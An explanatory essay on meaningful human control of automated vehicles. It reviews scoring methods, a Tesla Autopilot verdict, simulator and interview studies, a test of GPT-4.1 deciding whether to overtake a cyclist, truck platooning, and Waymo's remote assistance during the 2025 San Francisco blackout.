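An assessor scores each person on each aspect, on a six-point scale with 5 at the top. The highest score for an aspect counts, because one fully capable person may be enough. The assessor then compares it with the result from the row above and carries the lower number down:

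result for this row = min(result from the row above, highest score in this row).

The result for D is the system's final score. In Santoni de Sio and colleagues' example, a dual-mode car gets 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, and 2 each for understanding the system and understanding responsibility. Its final score is 2 out of 5. Unlike the sum in the cyclist model, this method does not let a strong aspect make up for a weak one.

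It has a different flaw, which invented scores for a driver and an engineer bring out:

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Result carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understands the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understands responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although the driver barely understands it and the engineer hardly feels responsible for it. Tracing requires both kinds of understanding in the same person, but the table uses the highest score for each kind, even if the scores come from different people. The assessor could fix this by first taking the lower of C and D for each person, which is 1 for both, and then choosing the highest, for a final score of 1.

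The numbers are subjective judgements, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues say. The table is most useful for showing where a chain of control is weakest.

### Fault divided between driver and maker

A court can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer, even when understanding was also divided between them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

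The driver was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. As in the crash near Williston, the car responded to a proximal input, in this case the pedal, that conflicted with the driver's wish not to hit anyone.

The jury found two parties responsible, which counts against the idea that automation leaves nobody to blame. But the verdict does not rule out every kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in active responsibility, where people are unable or unmotivated to meet their obligations in the first place. A jury can assign all of the fault even if nobody understood the whole system before the crash.

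The driver's larger share also raises a worry that Santoni de Sio and colleagues take from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for what they could not control. The term only partly fits the Key Largo driver, because he could have left the phone where it was. It would fit better if he had been watching the road and the car had given him only a second to react.

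## What do experiments show about whether automated cars follow human reasons?

Researchers at Delft have used a simulator to put attentive drivers in a car that suddenly does something dangerous, and had them rate how much control they felt. They have also interviewed drivers and experts about the reasons they thought a car had followed or ought to follow. In tests of software that recommends when a car should overtake, they changed the reasons or the facts and counted how often the output changed. A driver can feel in control of a car that doesn't respond to her, so the ratings don't show whether the car followed her reasons. Changes in the software's output don't show that it followed human reasons either, because the output can change in a way that nobody's reasons support.

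### Steering away from a motorcyclist

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues mainly tested the operational level. Twenty-four drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, and the drivers had no pedals. Slower traffic forced them to repeatedly move into the opposite lane and back between oncoming vehicles. Overtaking is a tactical manoeuvre, but the drivers had little choice about it here.

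The automation steered along a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. In every automated trial, this path would make the car hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. The car gave no warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might cause collisions and that drivers would have to intervene.

Each driver made one trip with manual steering and then eight with automation, four under haptic shared control and four under traded control. With T_d for the driver's torque (turning force) on the wheel and T_a for the automation's, a simplified version of the two modes is

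shared control: T = T_d + T_a

traded control: T = T_d + α·T_a.

Under shared control, the steering always combines the driver's and the automation's torques, so the driver feels the automation pulling and can pull against it. Under traded control, the automation's authority, α, dropped to 0 when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and began to return only after the driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. On a wheel with a radius of 18 centimetres, taking over therefore required a push of only about 1.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple.

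After each automated trip, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing to give designers more practical guidance.

| Property of a system under meaningful human control | What the drivers rated |
|---|---|
| It has a clearly defined moral operational design domain and stays inside it | Nothing, because both modes had the same domain |
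| People and the system have compatible representations of each other and the situation | Whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they were working together |
| People have enough ability and authority to control it | Whether the driver had sufficient control |
| Its actions are linked to at least one human who is aware of being responsible | Whether the driver felt responsible for the driving task |

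A moral operational design domain extends the engineers' list of roads and weather conditions to include the moral limits within which a system may act. The remaining two statements were about feeling safe and trusting the car.

### A car that seemed to understand

Shared control did better on several measures of behaviour. When the automation steered towards the motorcyclist, drivers under shared control reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner. They also needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes course. George and colleagues found no difference between the modes in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the steering, or how hard the driver and automation pushed against each other.

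They also counted more takeovers under shared control, but they defined a takeover differently in each mode. Under traded control, it happened when the driver's torque crossed the threshold, and under shared control, when driver and automation began to push in opposite directions. Reaction times relied on the same definitions, which may partly explain the differences in both measures. The difference in time to collision was modest (0.35 standard deviations), but it does not depend on how takeovers were defined, so it is the best evidence in the study that shared control helped drivers act on their wish not to hit anyone.

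Drivers also reported more control, a better understanding of the car, a stronger sense of working together, and more safety and trust with shared control. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so later experiments need to test these differences. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

George and colleagues made 15 predictions about how drivers' ratings would relate to behaviour, and only one held. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). About one in 20 such tests would give a false positive by chance, but this result would remain significant even after a strict correction for 15 tests, which lowers the threshold for p to 0.0033. Another result was significant but opposite to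 the prediction, with drivers giving higher ratings for control on trips where they had reacted later to the failure.

The car's target path was recorded in advance and its settings were fixed, so nothing the drivers did could change that path. George and colleagues point this out, and conclude that a feeling of mutual understanding may depend more on careful tuning than on any ability to adapt. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the rating as a measure of tracking. A driver who happens to want the recorded path meets little conflict and feels understood, but the path would have been the same if she had wanted a different one. A manufacturer could probably also improve the rating by making the wheel softer.

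Torque conflict may still be useful as a warning. When the driver and the automation pull hard in opposite directions, the automation is probably not doing what the driver intends, and a car can measure the conflict as it happens. But the absence of conflict proves little, since the driver's intentions may match the automation's actions by chance, or the driver may not be paying attention.

The drivers' comments at the end of the experiment show that a single rating can hide many different factors. Some felt in control because they could easily override the car, while one felt less in control because the speed was fixed. Sorting these comments took judgement. Two researchers coded 57 possible factors, initially agreed on 38, and settled the rest by discussion.

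The drivers were students and researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36. George and colleagues deliberately used simple controllers, without the audible warnings that a real traded-control system might give, so their comparison does not extend to every shared-control or traded-control system. The experiment was also poorly suited to testing their suggestion that shared control may counteract complacency. Every automated trip contained a failure, and each driver spent only about 14 minutes with the automation, too little for the boredom that makes supervisors slow to take over.

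### What Tesla drivers said about braking and changing lanes

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, turned to people who used automation on real roads. They had interviews with 103 users of "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system that Tesla was then testing, and judged 99 of them good enough to use. A program searched the transcripts for a word about a driving task, such as "brake", close to a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". The researchers then read each passage and decided whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Three of the tasks were operational (braking, accelerating and keeping in lane) and one was tactical (changing lanes). Adding up their counts for all four gives the following totals:

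| What the driver expressed | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver in these passages felt unsafe while the car was doing what they wanted. In 13 passages, the driver felt safe even though the car was not doing what they wanted. One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and felt very safe because they could correct the car this way.

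Another driver described how the car kept moving into lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to follow the driver's reasons, because the car did something unexpected. But the driver presumably wanted to make good progress, and the car served that aim better than the driver's own choice of lane would have. A study that counts only operational and tactical reasons will miss this, because the reason the car followed was strategic.

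The table probably makes the link between tracking and feeling safe look stronger than it is. The evidence about how the driver felt and what the car did came from the same few sentences, and people who complain that they felt unsafe will usually mention something the car did wrong. Suryana and colleagues recommend combining interviews with data recorded by the car. This would help but not solve the problem completely, because a driver whose car has never encountered a crossing lorry cannot report that it fails to detect one.

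Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same interviews for tracing as well as tracking, in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They attributed failures of tracking to the limits of the technology, bad weather and poor roads, and differences between how well the system performed and how satisfied its users were. They used "expectations" to mean reasons. This is convenient for interviews, but it blurs Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons, since a driver may expect the car to tailgate even though it should not.

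The drivers interviewed were not typical either. The researchers found them mostly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen who could use the Beta partly by their safety scores. Nordhoff, who worked on both analyses, had already published findings from the interviews in 2023, so the software the drivers described is now at least about three years old.

### Should the car cross a double yellow line?

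The drivers in these studies mostly wanted the car to do something legal. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked what should happen when a tactical choice conflicts with a norm. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, whose fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

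The researchers began by asking experts what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, efficiency, comfort, fairness and compliance with the rules. Many categories appeared at more than one level. Experts treated compliance as a duty to society, as a way of looking predictable to other drivers, and as a matter of recording when the car ran a red light. Efficiency could mean planning a quick trip or not hesitating at a junction. These answers support the idea that people's reasons range from distal to proximal, but they also show that where a reason like efficiency falls on that scale depends on which decision the car is making.

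The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist on a road where a double yellow line prohibited overtaking. They read that the passenger had to get to an important meeting, that the cyclist was going half as fast as the car, and that the opposite lane was empty. Suryana and colleagues asked them what would happen next and why. Some experts also said what ought to happen, although they were not directly asked.

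Only one expert, the only specialist in law, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six who thought it should overtake, though it also describes one of them as a strict believer in following rules, which may be a slip. They argued that a car crawling behind a cyclist holds up traffic, frustrates its passengers and makes the cyclist uncomfortable. Some also thought overtaking would be safer, since a long queue might tempt other drivers into something more dangerous. Other experts, however, gave safety as the reason the car would stay behind the cyclist.

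These opinions conflict with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm. The traffic law is more distal than the passenger's wish to be on time, so under the first rule the car would have to stay behind the cyclist. The six experts accepted overtaking despite the law when the road was clear and several other reasons favoured it. They also treated safety, which is as distal as any reason, as non-negotiable, so they were not simply putting proximal reasons first. They seem to have judged how much each reason mattered in this situation, which a ranking by distance cannot reflect.

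A six-to-one split in opinion does not justify breaking the law, because most of the experts only predicted what would happen and nobody interviewed the regulator who had the line painted. That regulator may have known something about the road that a short video does not show, such as a hidden driveway. Designers can learn from the study which considerations experts find relevant, and can see a case in which a rigid order of priorities leads to a result that many experts reject.

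### Choosing between possible paths

The same group has tried to build such reasons into the software that plans a car's movements. Many automated cars have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting what they will do, planning a path and steering along it. Suryana's dissertation describes a supervisory layer that works alongside an existing planner. Engineers identify the relevant people and translate their reasons into a form a computer can use. The layer then scores each path the planner is considering by how well it fits those reasons, so the car can take the best one without a new controller.

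Suppose the car behind the cyclist can take two paths, and engineers have scored each path from 0 to 1 for each of three people. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Passenger: arrive on time | Cyclist: not be followed closely | Regulator: do not cross the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Overtake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

With equal weights, the car overtakes. If the regulator's reason counts double, staying behind scores higher, 2.6 to 1.7. The weights are as open to dispute as those in the 2020 cyclist model, but this method has the advantage of recording whose reasons supported the choice. An investigator could see that the car overtook for the sake of the passenger and the cyclist, against the regulator's wishes.

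A car with such a layer will respond to the reasons in its table because the engineers built it to. That response is very little evidence of tracking until somebody checks that the table matches people's reasons. In the example, a cyclist might mind a close pass more than being followed, and the car would then be responding to a reason she does not have. A useful experiment would compare the scores with what cyclists, passengers and regulators say about the same paths.

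The method also needs access to the paths that a planner is comparing. Some newer systems use a single model to turn images into decisions and have no list of paths to inspect, as Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues explain in *CARE-Drive* (2026). For these systems, researchers can change the inputs and observe the outputs.

### A language model behind the cyclist

CARE-Drive is a test of this kind for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Suryana and colleagues recreated the cyclist scene in a driving simulator. They gave the models a picture of the road, figures such as speeds and lane width, and a choice between overtaking and staying behind. The choice is tactical, but the reasons for it range from the passenger being in a hurry to the law.

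The car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds, and the road ahead was clear. The researchers used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and repeated each test 30 times. The models first made the choice without any list of reasons. The researchers then added all 13 categories from the expert interviews and told the models to put physical safety first and weigh the others against each other. In some tests, they also told the model to reason step by step, or to explore both options as separate branches before choosing.

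| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Reasons, separate branches | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

None of the models ever chose to overtake without being given the human reasons. With them, the largest model usually or always did, while the smallest did so only when it also had instructions about how to reason.

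The test cannot show which of the 13 reasons mattered, because the models always received all of them or none. The text also presented legality as something to weigh, which alone might have been enough to stop the models from strictly obeying the yellow line. Testing them with an equally long list about irrelevant matters, or with one that favoured staying behind, would have helped to separate these explanations.

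The second part of the test was harder because the researchers kept the reasons the same and changed the facts. They used the largest model with separate branches, chosen because it most often agreed with the experts. With no limit on the length of its explanation, the model overtook in 77 per cent of runs on the clear road and in 93 per cent when a vehicle was coming the other way, 8.5 seconds from a collision. This is strange for a system that is supposed to put safety first. Suryana and colleagues count the 93 per cent as agreement with the experts, but the experts had watched a video in which the opposite lane was empty.

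When the researchers asked for an explanation only a few sentences long, the same model overtook in 97 per cent of runs on the clear road and never with the oncoming vehicle. The request for brevity made the model's choices look much more sensible, even though it is not a reason for or against overtaking. The longer answers also took almost 20 seconds with the oncoming vehicle, too long for a decision about a gap of 8.5 seconds.

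To see which facts mattered, the researchers kept the picture with the oncoming vehicle and varied five things in the text. There were 120 combinations, each with 30 runs, and they summarised the results in an equation:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.95 + 3.02·O + 1.33·B − 0.87·U − 0.05·F − 4.18·L.

Here p is the chance that the model overtakes. O is the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle, on a scale from 0 (1.7 seconds) to 1 (8.5 seconds). B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, and U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry. F is the time spent behind the cyclist, on a scale from 0 (12 seconds) to 1 (24 seconds), and L is 1 if the explanation must be short. A positive coefficient makes overtaking more likely.

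When all the variables are at 0, the model overtakes in about 12 per cent of cases. Lengthening the time to collision to 8.5 seconds raises this to 74 per cent, which is the right direction for safety. A vehicle behind raises it from 12 to 35 per cent, which fits the experts' concern about holding up traffic. But a passenger in a hurry lowers it to under 6 per cent, even though the hurry is a reason to overtake. The time spent behind the cyclist has no clear effect, although the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's impatience should both grow with it.

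The request for a short explanation has the largest effect. With 8.5 seconds to the oncoming vehicle, it reduces the predicted chance of overtaking from 74 to about 4 per cent. The reasons of the people on the road have not changed, so this is a failure of tracking even if staying behind is the better choice.

Suryana and colleagues also connected the model to a simulated car, with explanations kept short so that it answered in time. The car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind when there was an oncoming vehicle, which shows that such a model can direct a car. But in the tests with short explanations and an oncoming vehicle, the model hardly ever overtook, whatever the other facts were. The researchers report that the model is sensitive to several different reasons, but this is mostly true of the version that is too slow to drive.

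The paper's abstract presents CARE-Drive as a way to test whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but in the discussion the researchers say they do not claim causal relationships. Both statements need some adjustment. The researchers controlled the text and repeated the test many times, which is good evidence that adding the reasons changed the outputs. They cannot tell whether the model used those reasons in the way its explanation described. The models are also old. GPT-5.2 was available at the time, but the researchers left it out because of cost and access, so the test would have to be run again for newer models.

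### What would count as testing tracing?

None of these methods fully tests whether at least one person understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. CARE-Drive and the supervisory layer concern only what the car or model does. The simulator study comes closer because it includes a question about feeling responsible, but George and colleagues acknowledge that this covers only a person's awareness of responsibility, not whether others could trace an outcome back to that person. The question about understanding the car also measures a feeling, so a driver could rate her understanding 9 out of 10 and still be wrong about what the car would do next.

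George and colleagues think that telling the drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough for them to accept it. But the drivers' comments suggest that their sense of responsibility varied. Some felt less responsible on quiet, straight stretches, or when their hands had nothing to do under traded control. One felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a movement. One driver felt more responsible out of distrust, because the system was new and seemed unreliable.

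In the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana goes further and claims that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The comments about quiet roads lend this some support, but "only" is too strong, because every automated trip in the simulator included a hazard and there was no trip without one for comparison. Keeping drivers alert to possible danger in this way would also be an odd design goal, since a car that works well gives its driver fewer and fewer reasons to see danger.

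In their 2025 analysis of the Tesla interviews, Suryana and colleagues looked at tracing in more practical terms and found that it varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and whether they were using Autopilot or the Full Self-Driving Beta. The same driver might therefore meet the tracing condition in one mode but not the other. Tesla had warned Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but a driver who accepts this warning may still not know which errors to expect.

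In a better test, researchers would ask drivers to predict what the car will do in situations it handles badly, such as the approach to the motorcyclist, and compare their predictions with what happens. The researchers would also ask the same drivers what they think they are responsible for, because one person has to meet both parts of the condition. If no driver met both parts, the researchers would have to put the same questions to the engineers who designed the system and the officials who approved it.

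## How do people who are not steering control the vehicle?

Drivers in the Delft simulator could always push back against the steering wheel. Many people who influence an automated vehicle have no steering wheel, or cannot see enough of the road to use theirs well. Some sit in the truck ahead or in a control room in another country, and others finished their work on the vehicle long before the trip.

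### The driver of a following truck

In a truck platoon, two or more trucks drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. A radio link sends the lead truck's speed and acceleration to the trucks behind, which copy its movements. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) describes how a driver joins a platoon. He comes up behind the last truck and sends a request to join. Once the lead driver accepts, the automation takes over his steering and speed and closes the gap to 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. He must then monitor the system, although the truck in front blocks almost all of his view.

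A short calculation shows why he cannot be responsible for emergency braking. Suppose both trucks are travelling at speed v when the leader brakes, and the follower brakes equally hard but τ seconds later. By the time both have stopped, the delay has used up v·τ metres of a gap that was 0.3·v metres to begin with. The trucks collide if

v·τ > 0.3·v, that is, if τ > 0.3 seconds,

whatever their speed. A driver who took one second to react would need a gap of 22 metres at 80 km/h. Automation that braked within a tenth of a second would need about 2 metres.

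*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) discusses the people who can influence a platoon. The table summarizes that discussion.

| Who | What they can influence | What limits their control |
|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | The route and speed of the whole platoon | Has to understand and trust a system that spans several trucks |
| Following driver | Their own truck, by taking it back or leaving the platoon | Blocked view, slow takeover, little say over the route |
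| Designer | Where trucks may form a platoon, and what happens at the limits | Cannot foresee every situation |
| Haulage planner, road authority, traffic controller, police | Destinations, permitted roads, speeds, lane closures | Mostly act on the trip or the traffic, not on one truck |

In one of the paper's two invented cases, five highly automated trucks are heading for a seaport. Several roads have closed in recent weeks, so the lead driver decides on the spot to leave the motorway early. Some of the drivers behind him notice, take back the steering and keep to the planned route. The others follow him into a suburb, where they get stuck and miss their delivery slot. The company's operations manager blames every driver who arrived late.

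The manager is partly right, because each truck would have responded if its own driver had steered. In that sense the following trucks tracked their drivers' proximal reasons. But in choosing an exit, they tracked the leader's plan instead of their own drivers' plan to reach the port. Calvert and colleagues therefore argue that the following drivers lacked meaningful control of their own trucks. In the 2018 version of the story, Calvert and colleagues extend this even to the drivers who got away, because those drivers were lucky to react in time. If they had been looking elsewhere, their trucks would have taken them to the wrong place.

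In terms of nested loops, a following truck steers by the truck ahead, and its own driver's trip plan is disconnected from the steering. The 2018 paper proposes reconnecting it by having each truck follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with its own driver's, and otherwise switch to its own driver's reasons. A truck bound for the port would then stay on the motorway by itself.

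This would have worked in the story, but the leader might have been right about the closed roads. In that case, a truck that left the platoon whenever the routes differed would have followed an outdated plan into a traffic jam. Splitting up a platoon with 7-metre gaps just before an exit is also risky. It would be better to tell the following drivers about the new route a few minutes earlier, while they still had time to choose. The 2018 paper makes a similar recommendation, that lead drivers should know what the others intend and following drivers should know what the platoon is doing.

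### Thirty metres from a work zone

In the 2021 paper's other case, nobody has time to choose. Three trucks approach a work zone that closes their lane. The lead driver expects the automation to change lanes, starts to doubt that it will, and swerves into the open lane at the last moment. His swerve is too sharp for the following trucks to copy automatically, so the second truck signals its driver to take over. The truck is 30 metres from the work zone and travelling at 20 metres per second, so he has 1.5 seconds. Both following trucks crash into the work zone.

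Even a good driver would probably have failed. Calvert and colleagues report a simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which 22 professional truck drivers needed two to three seconds on average to take back control from a platoon when they had been monitoring the system, and more than five when they had not. At 20 metres per second, the attentive drivers would have covered 40 to 60 metres before they had control. They then needed more than ten further seconds to engage fully with driving.

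Calvert and colleagues conclude that the platoon mostly met the tracking condition and that the main failure was in tracing, because nobody both understood the trucks and could act. This is too generous about tracking, since everyone involved wanted the trucks to stay out of the work zone and two of them drove into it. The swerve was outside the trucks' operational design domain, which explains why they didn't respond to that wish but doesn't mean they met the condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio counted the undetected lorry near Williston as a tracking failure, and this case should be counted the same way.

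It is also unclear who should have changed lanes in this case. Calvert and colleagues write elsewhere that lane changes always remain the responsibility of the following drivers. If so, these drivers should have steered around the work zone when they saw it instead of waiting for the leader. Perhaps they had mode confusion, meaning they lost track of what state the system was in and who was controlling it. An earlier warning would help with the 1.5 seconds, but it would not help a driver who believes someone else is responsible for changing lanes.

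One proposed remedy is a screen on the back of the leading truck that shows the road ahead. It would give the following driver better measurements, but he would still have to act on them from 7 metres behind. The 2018 paper reasonably concludes that he should not be responsible for how his truck moves in the platoon.

### Advice from a control room

A robotaxi has nobody on board who can take over, so companies employ people to help it from a distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls them remote assistance agents. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines.

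The agents answer questions and give advice, while the car's software still controls the steering and speed. A typical question is whether the car may cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed. The answer affects the car's next manoeuvre, so it belongs to Michon's tactical level. The passenger has already chosen the destination, and the software handles the operational level.

In one possible exception at Waymo, some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That comes close to operational control, but Waymo says it has happened only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which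 runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its specialists cannot drive them and only advise, for example about an unusual road closure, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver.

### When the link is slow or the queue is long

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A message and its reply therefore take 300 or 500 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 or 7 metres in that time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also notes that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

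The difference matters because a car that has stopped and sent a question can usually wait another half second, but may not be able to wait for a person to respond. The senator had asked how long it took for somebody to begin dealing with a car's request. Most companies gave figures of 100 to 300 milliseconds, which cannot include the time an agent needs to look at the scene and decide. Those figures measure the connection delay, which is only part of the delay in the loop.

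If the connection fails, the car has to operate without remote help. Several companies told the senator that their cars would then reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. Aurora says that its trucks must stay safe even if no specialist answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This principle is sound for one truck with a broken link, but it works less well when hundreds of cars need help on the same streets at once.

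On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

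Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 agents each need 30 seconds for a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut doubles the requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for a reply, however fast the connection is.

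The delays also affected people outside the cars. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials said that at least three Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo was also slower to answer its hotline for emergency crews. Both sides agreed that the city relied too much on those crews to remove disabled cars. Some of the people controlling the vehicles that night were therefore emergency workers who had never agreed to do so.

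A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. An agent who answers each car's request separately may free a car that has nowhere to go, because the car in front is still waiting its turn. To clear the street, somebody has to look at all the cars together and decide which should move first, and an agent can't do that by answering any of the questions the cars send.

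The blackout also exposed a weakness in the buffer that Calvert, Johnsen and George proposed in their 2024 chapter. When the buffer takes the form of a request for confirmation, it depends on people who can answer only so many requests, and an event that makes every car uncertain at once can overwhelm them. The chapter also recommends control centres for road vehicles, partly because driverless metros use them successfully. But ambulances don't have to cross metro tracks, so a stopped train doesn't block them as a stopped car can.

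### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies that the senator questioned claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His report contrasts this claim with an NTSB investigation, which found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The companies' assurance holds only when the software already has evidence that the advice is wrong. For example, it can reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors detect. But a car often requests help because its own evidence is unclear, and then it has little to check the answer against. In the school bus case, the human agent acted as a sensor in the feedback loop. The rule to stop for school buses was a good reference, but the car failed to follow it because the agent supplied a false measurement.

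So a remote agent can affect what a car does without the car tracking her reasons. The agent in this case presumably wanted to protect the children as much as anyone. It is harder to say whether she met the tracing condition. An agent needs little knowledge of the software to answer a question, but more to understand what the car will do with the answer. The report leaves open whether she held a US driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff abroad, and whether a slow connection had given her an outdated picture.

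### Designers, regulators and society

A remote agent can help one car through a junction, but changing how every car handles such junctions is a job for people further removed from the driving, such as designers and regulators. The Operational Process Design, a process diagram that Calvert and colleagues added to their 2024 framework, shows two routes for feedback from the road. One goes straight to the vehicle's designers, and the other goes through society, which can press the government and regulators to act.

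The diagram divides changes into four kinds, based on how close to the vehicle they start and whether anyone intends them.

| | Deliberate (explicit) | Undeliberate (implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the vehicle (proximal) | A driver turns on a speed limiter | A driver or the software keeps a longer gap after a near miss |
| Far from the vehicle (distal) | A maker changes the software, or a regulator requires training | Work on a road for another purpose happens to help the automation |

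Calvert and colleagues focus on explicit distal updating and implicit proximal updating. They leave out the speed limiter example because it belongs to normal driving, and the roadworks example because it depends on luck, which people can't rely on.

In two of their examples, both from 2021, feedback reached the designer by different routes through the diagram. In the first, it went directly to the designer. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes while moving, reported itself to NHTSA, recalled the cars and changed the system. In the second, the feedback passed through society and the regulator first. Tesla's cars let people, including the driver, play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. After complaints in the media, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla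 had locked the games while the car was in motion.

In the Tesla case, the games were originally unavailable in a moving car, until Tesla made them available at the end of 2020. Calvert and colleagues define explicit distal updating as an improvement in meaningful human control, so the 2020 change would not count, even though it was just as deliberate as the later change and came from the same designers. The term would be clearer if it covered any deliberate change from outside, with the effect on people's control assessed separately.

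Implicit proximal updating can go wrong too. Calvert and colleagues suggest that a driver who nearly crashed while playing a game would have learned something about her role. A driver who played for months without an incident would have learned the opposite lesson. Software that learns from other road users raises a further problem, discussed in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023). If most people speed on a road, a car trained to imitate them will speed there too. This might make the car more predictable, but it would in effect repeal the speed limit for that car without consulting the legislators who set it. Mecacci and colleagues argue that designers should not take over the legislator's role in this way, and that the useful question is who should control which part of the traffic system.

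### One slow loop, with dates

The San Francisco blackout started a loop of this kind, which took days instead of milliseconds.

| Part of the loop | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Traffic lights fail, and cars send more requests than agents can answer | 20 December 2025 |
| Measurement | Waymo counts junctions crossed and finds the backlog; the city records blocked emergency vehicles | From 20 December |
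| Comparison | Waymo and outside experts discuss what went wrong | 22 and 23 December |
| Correction | Waymo says that it will change its software to handle power failures better | 23 December |
| Check | City officials question Waymo at a hearing | Later |

The announcement came three days after the failure, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). That is very fast for a change to a whole fleet, but the right fix depends on what caused the failure. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and said that it did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, better software will reduce the number of questions, but the company also needs a plan for those that remain, such as adding staff or taking cars off the road earlier.

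The check is the weakest part of the loop. A hearing can establish what happened and extract a promise. Only another large power failure, which may be years away, or a realistic simulation of one would show whether the cars now send the agents fewer questions and the agents answer them in time.

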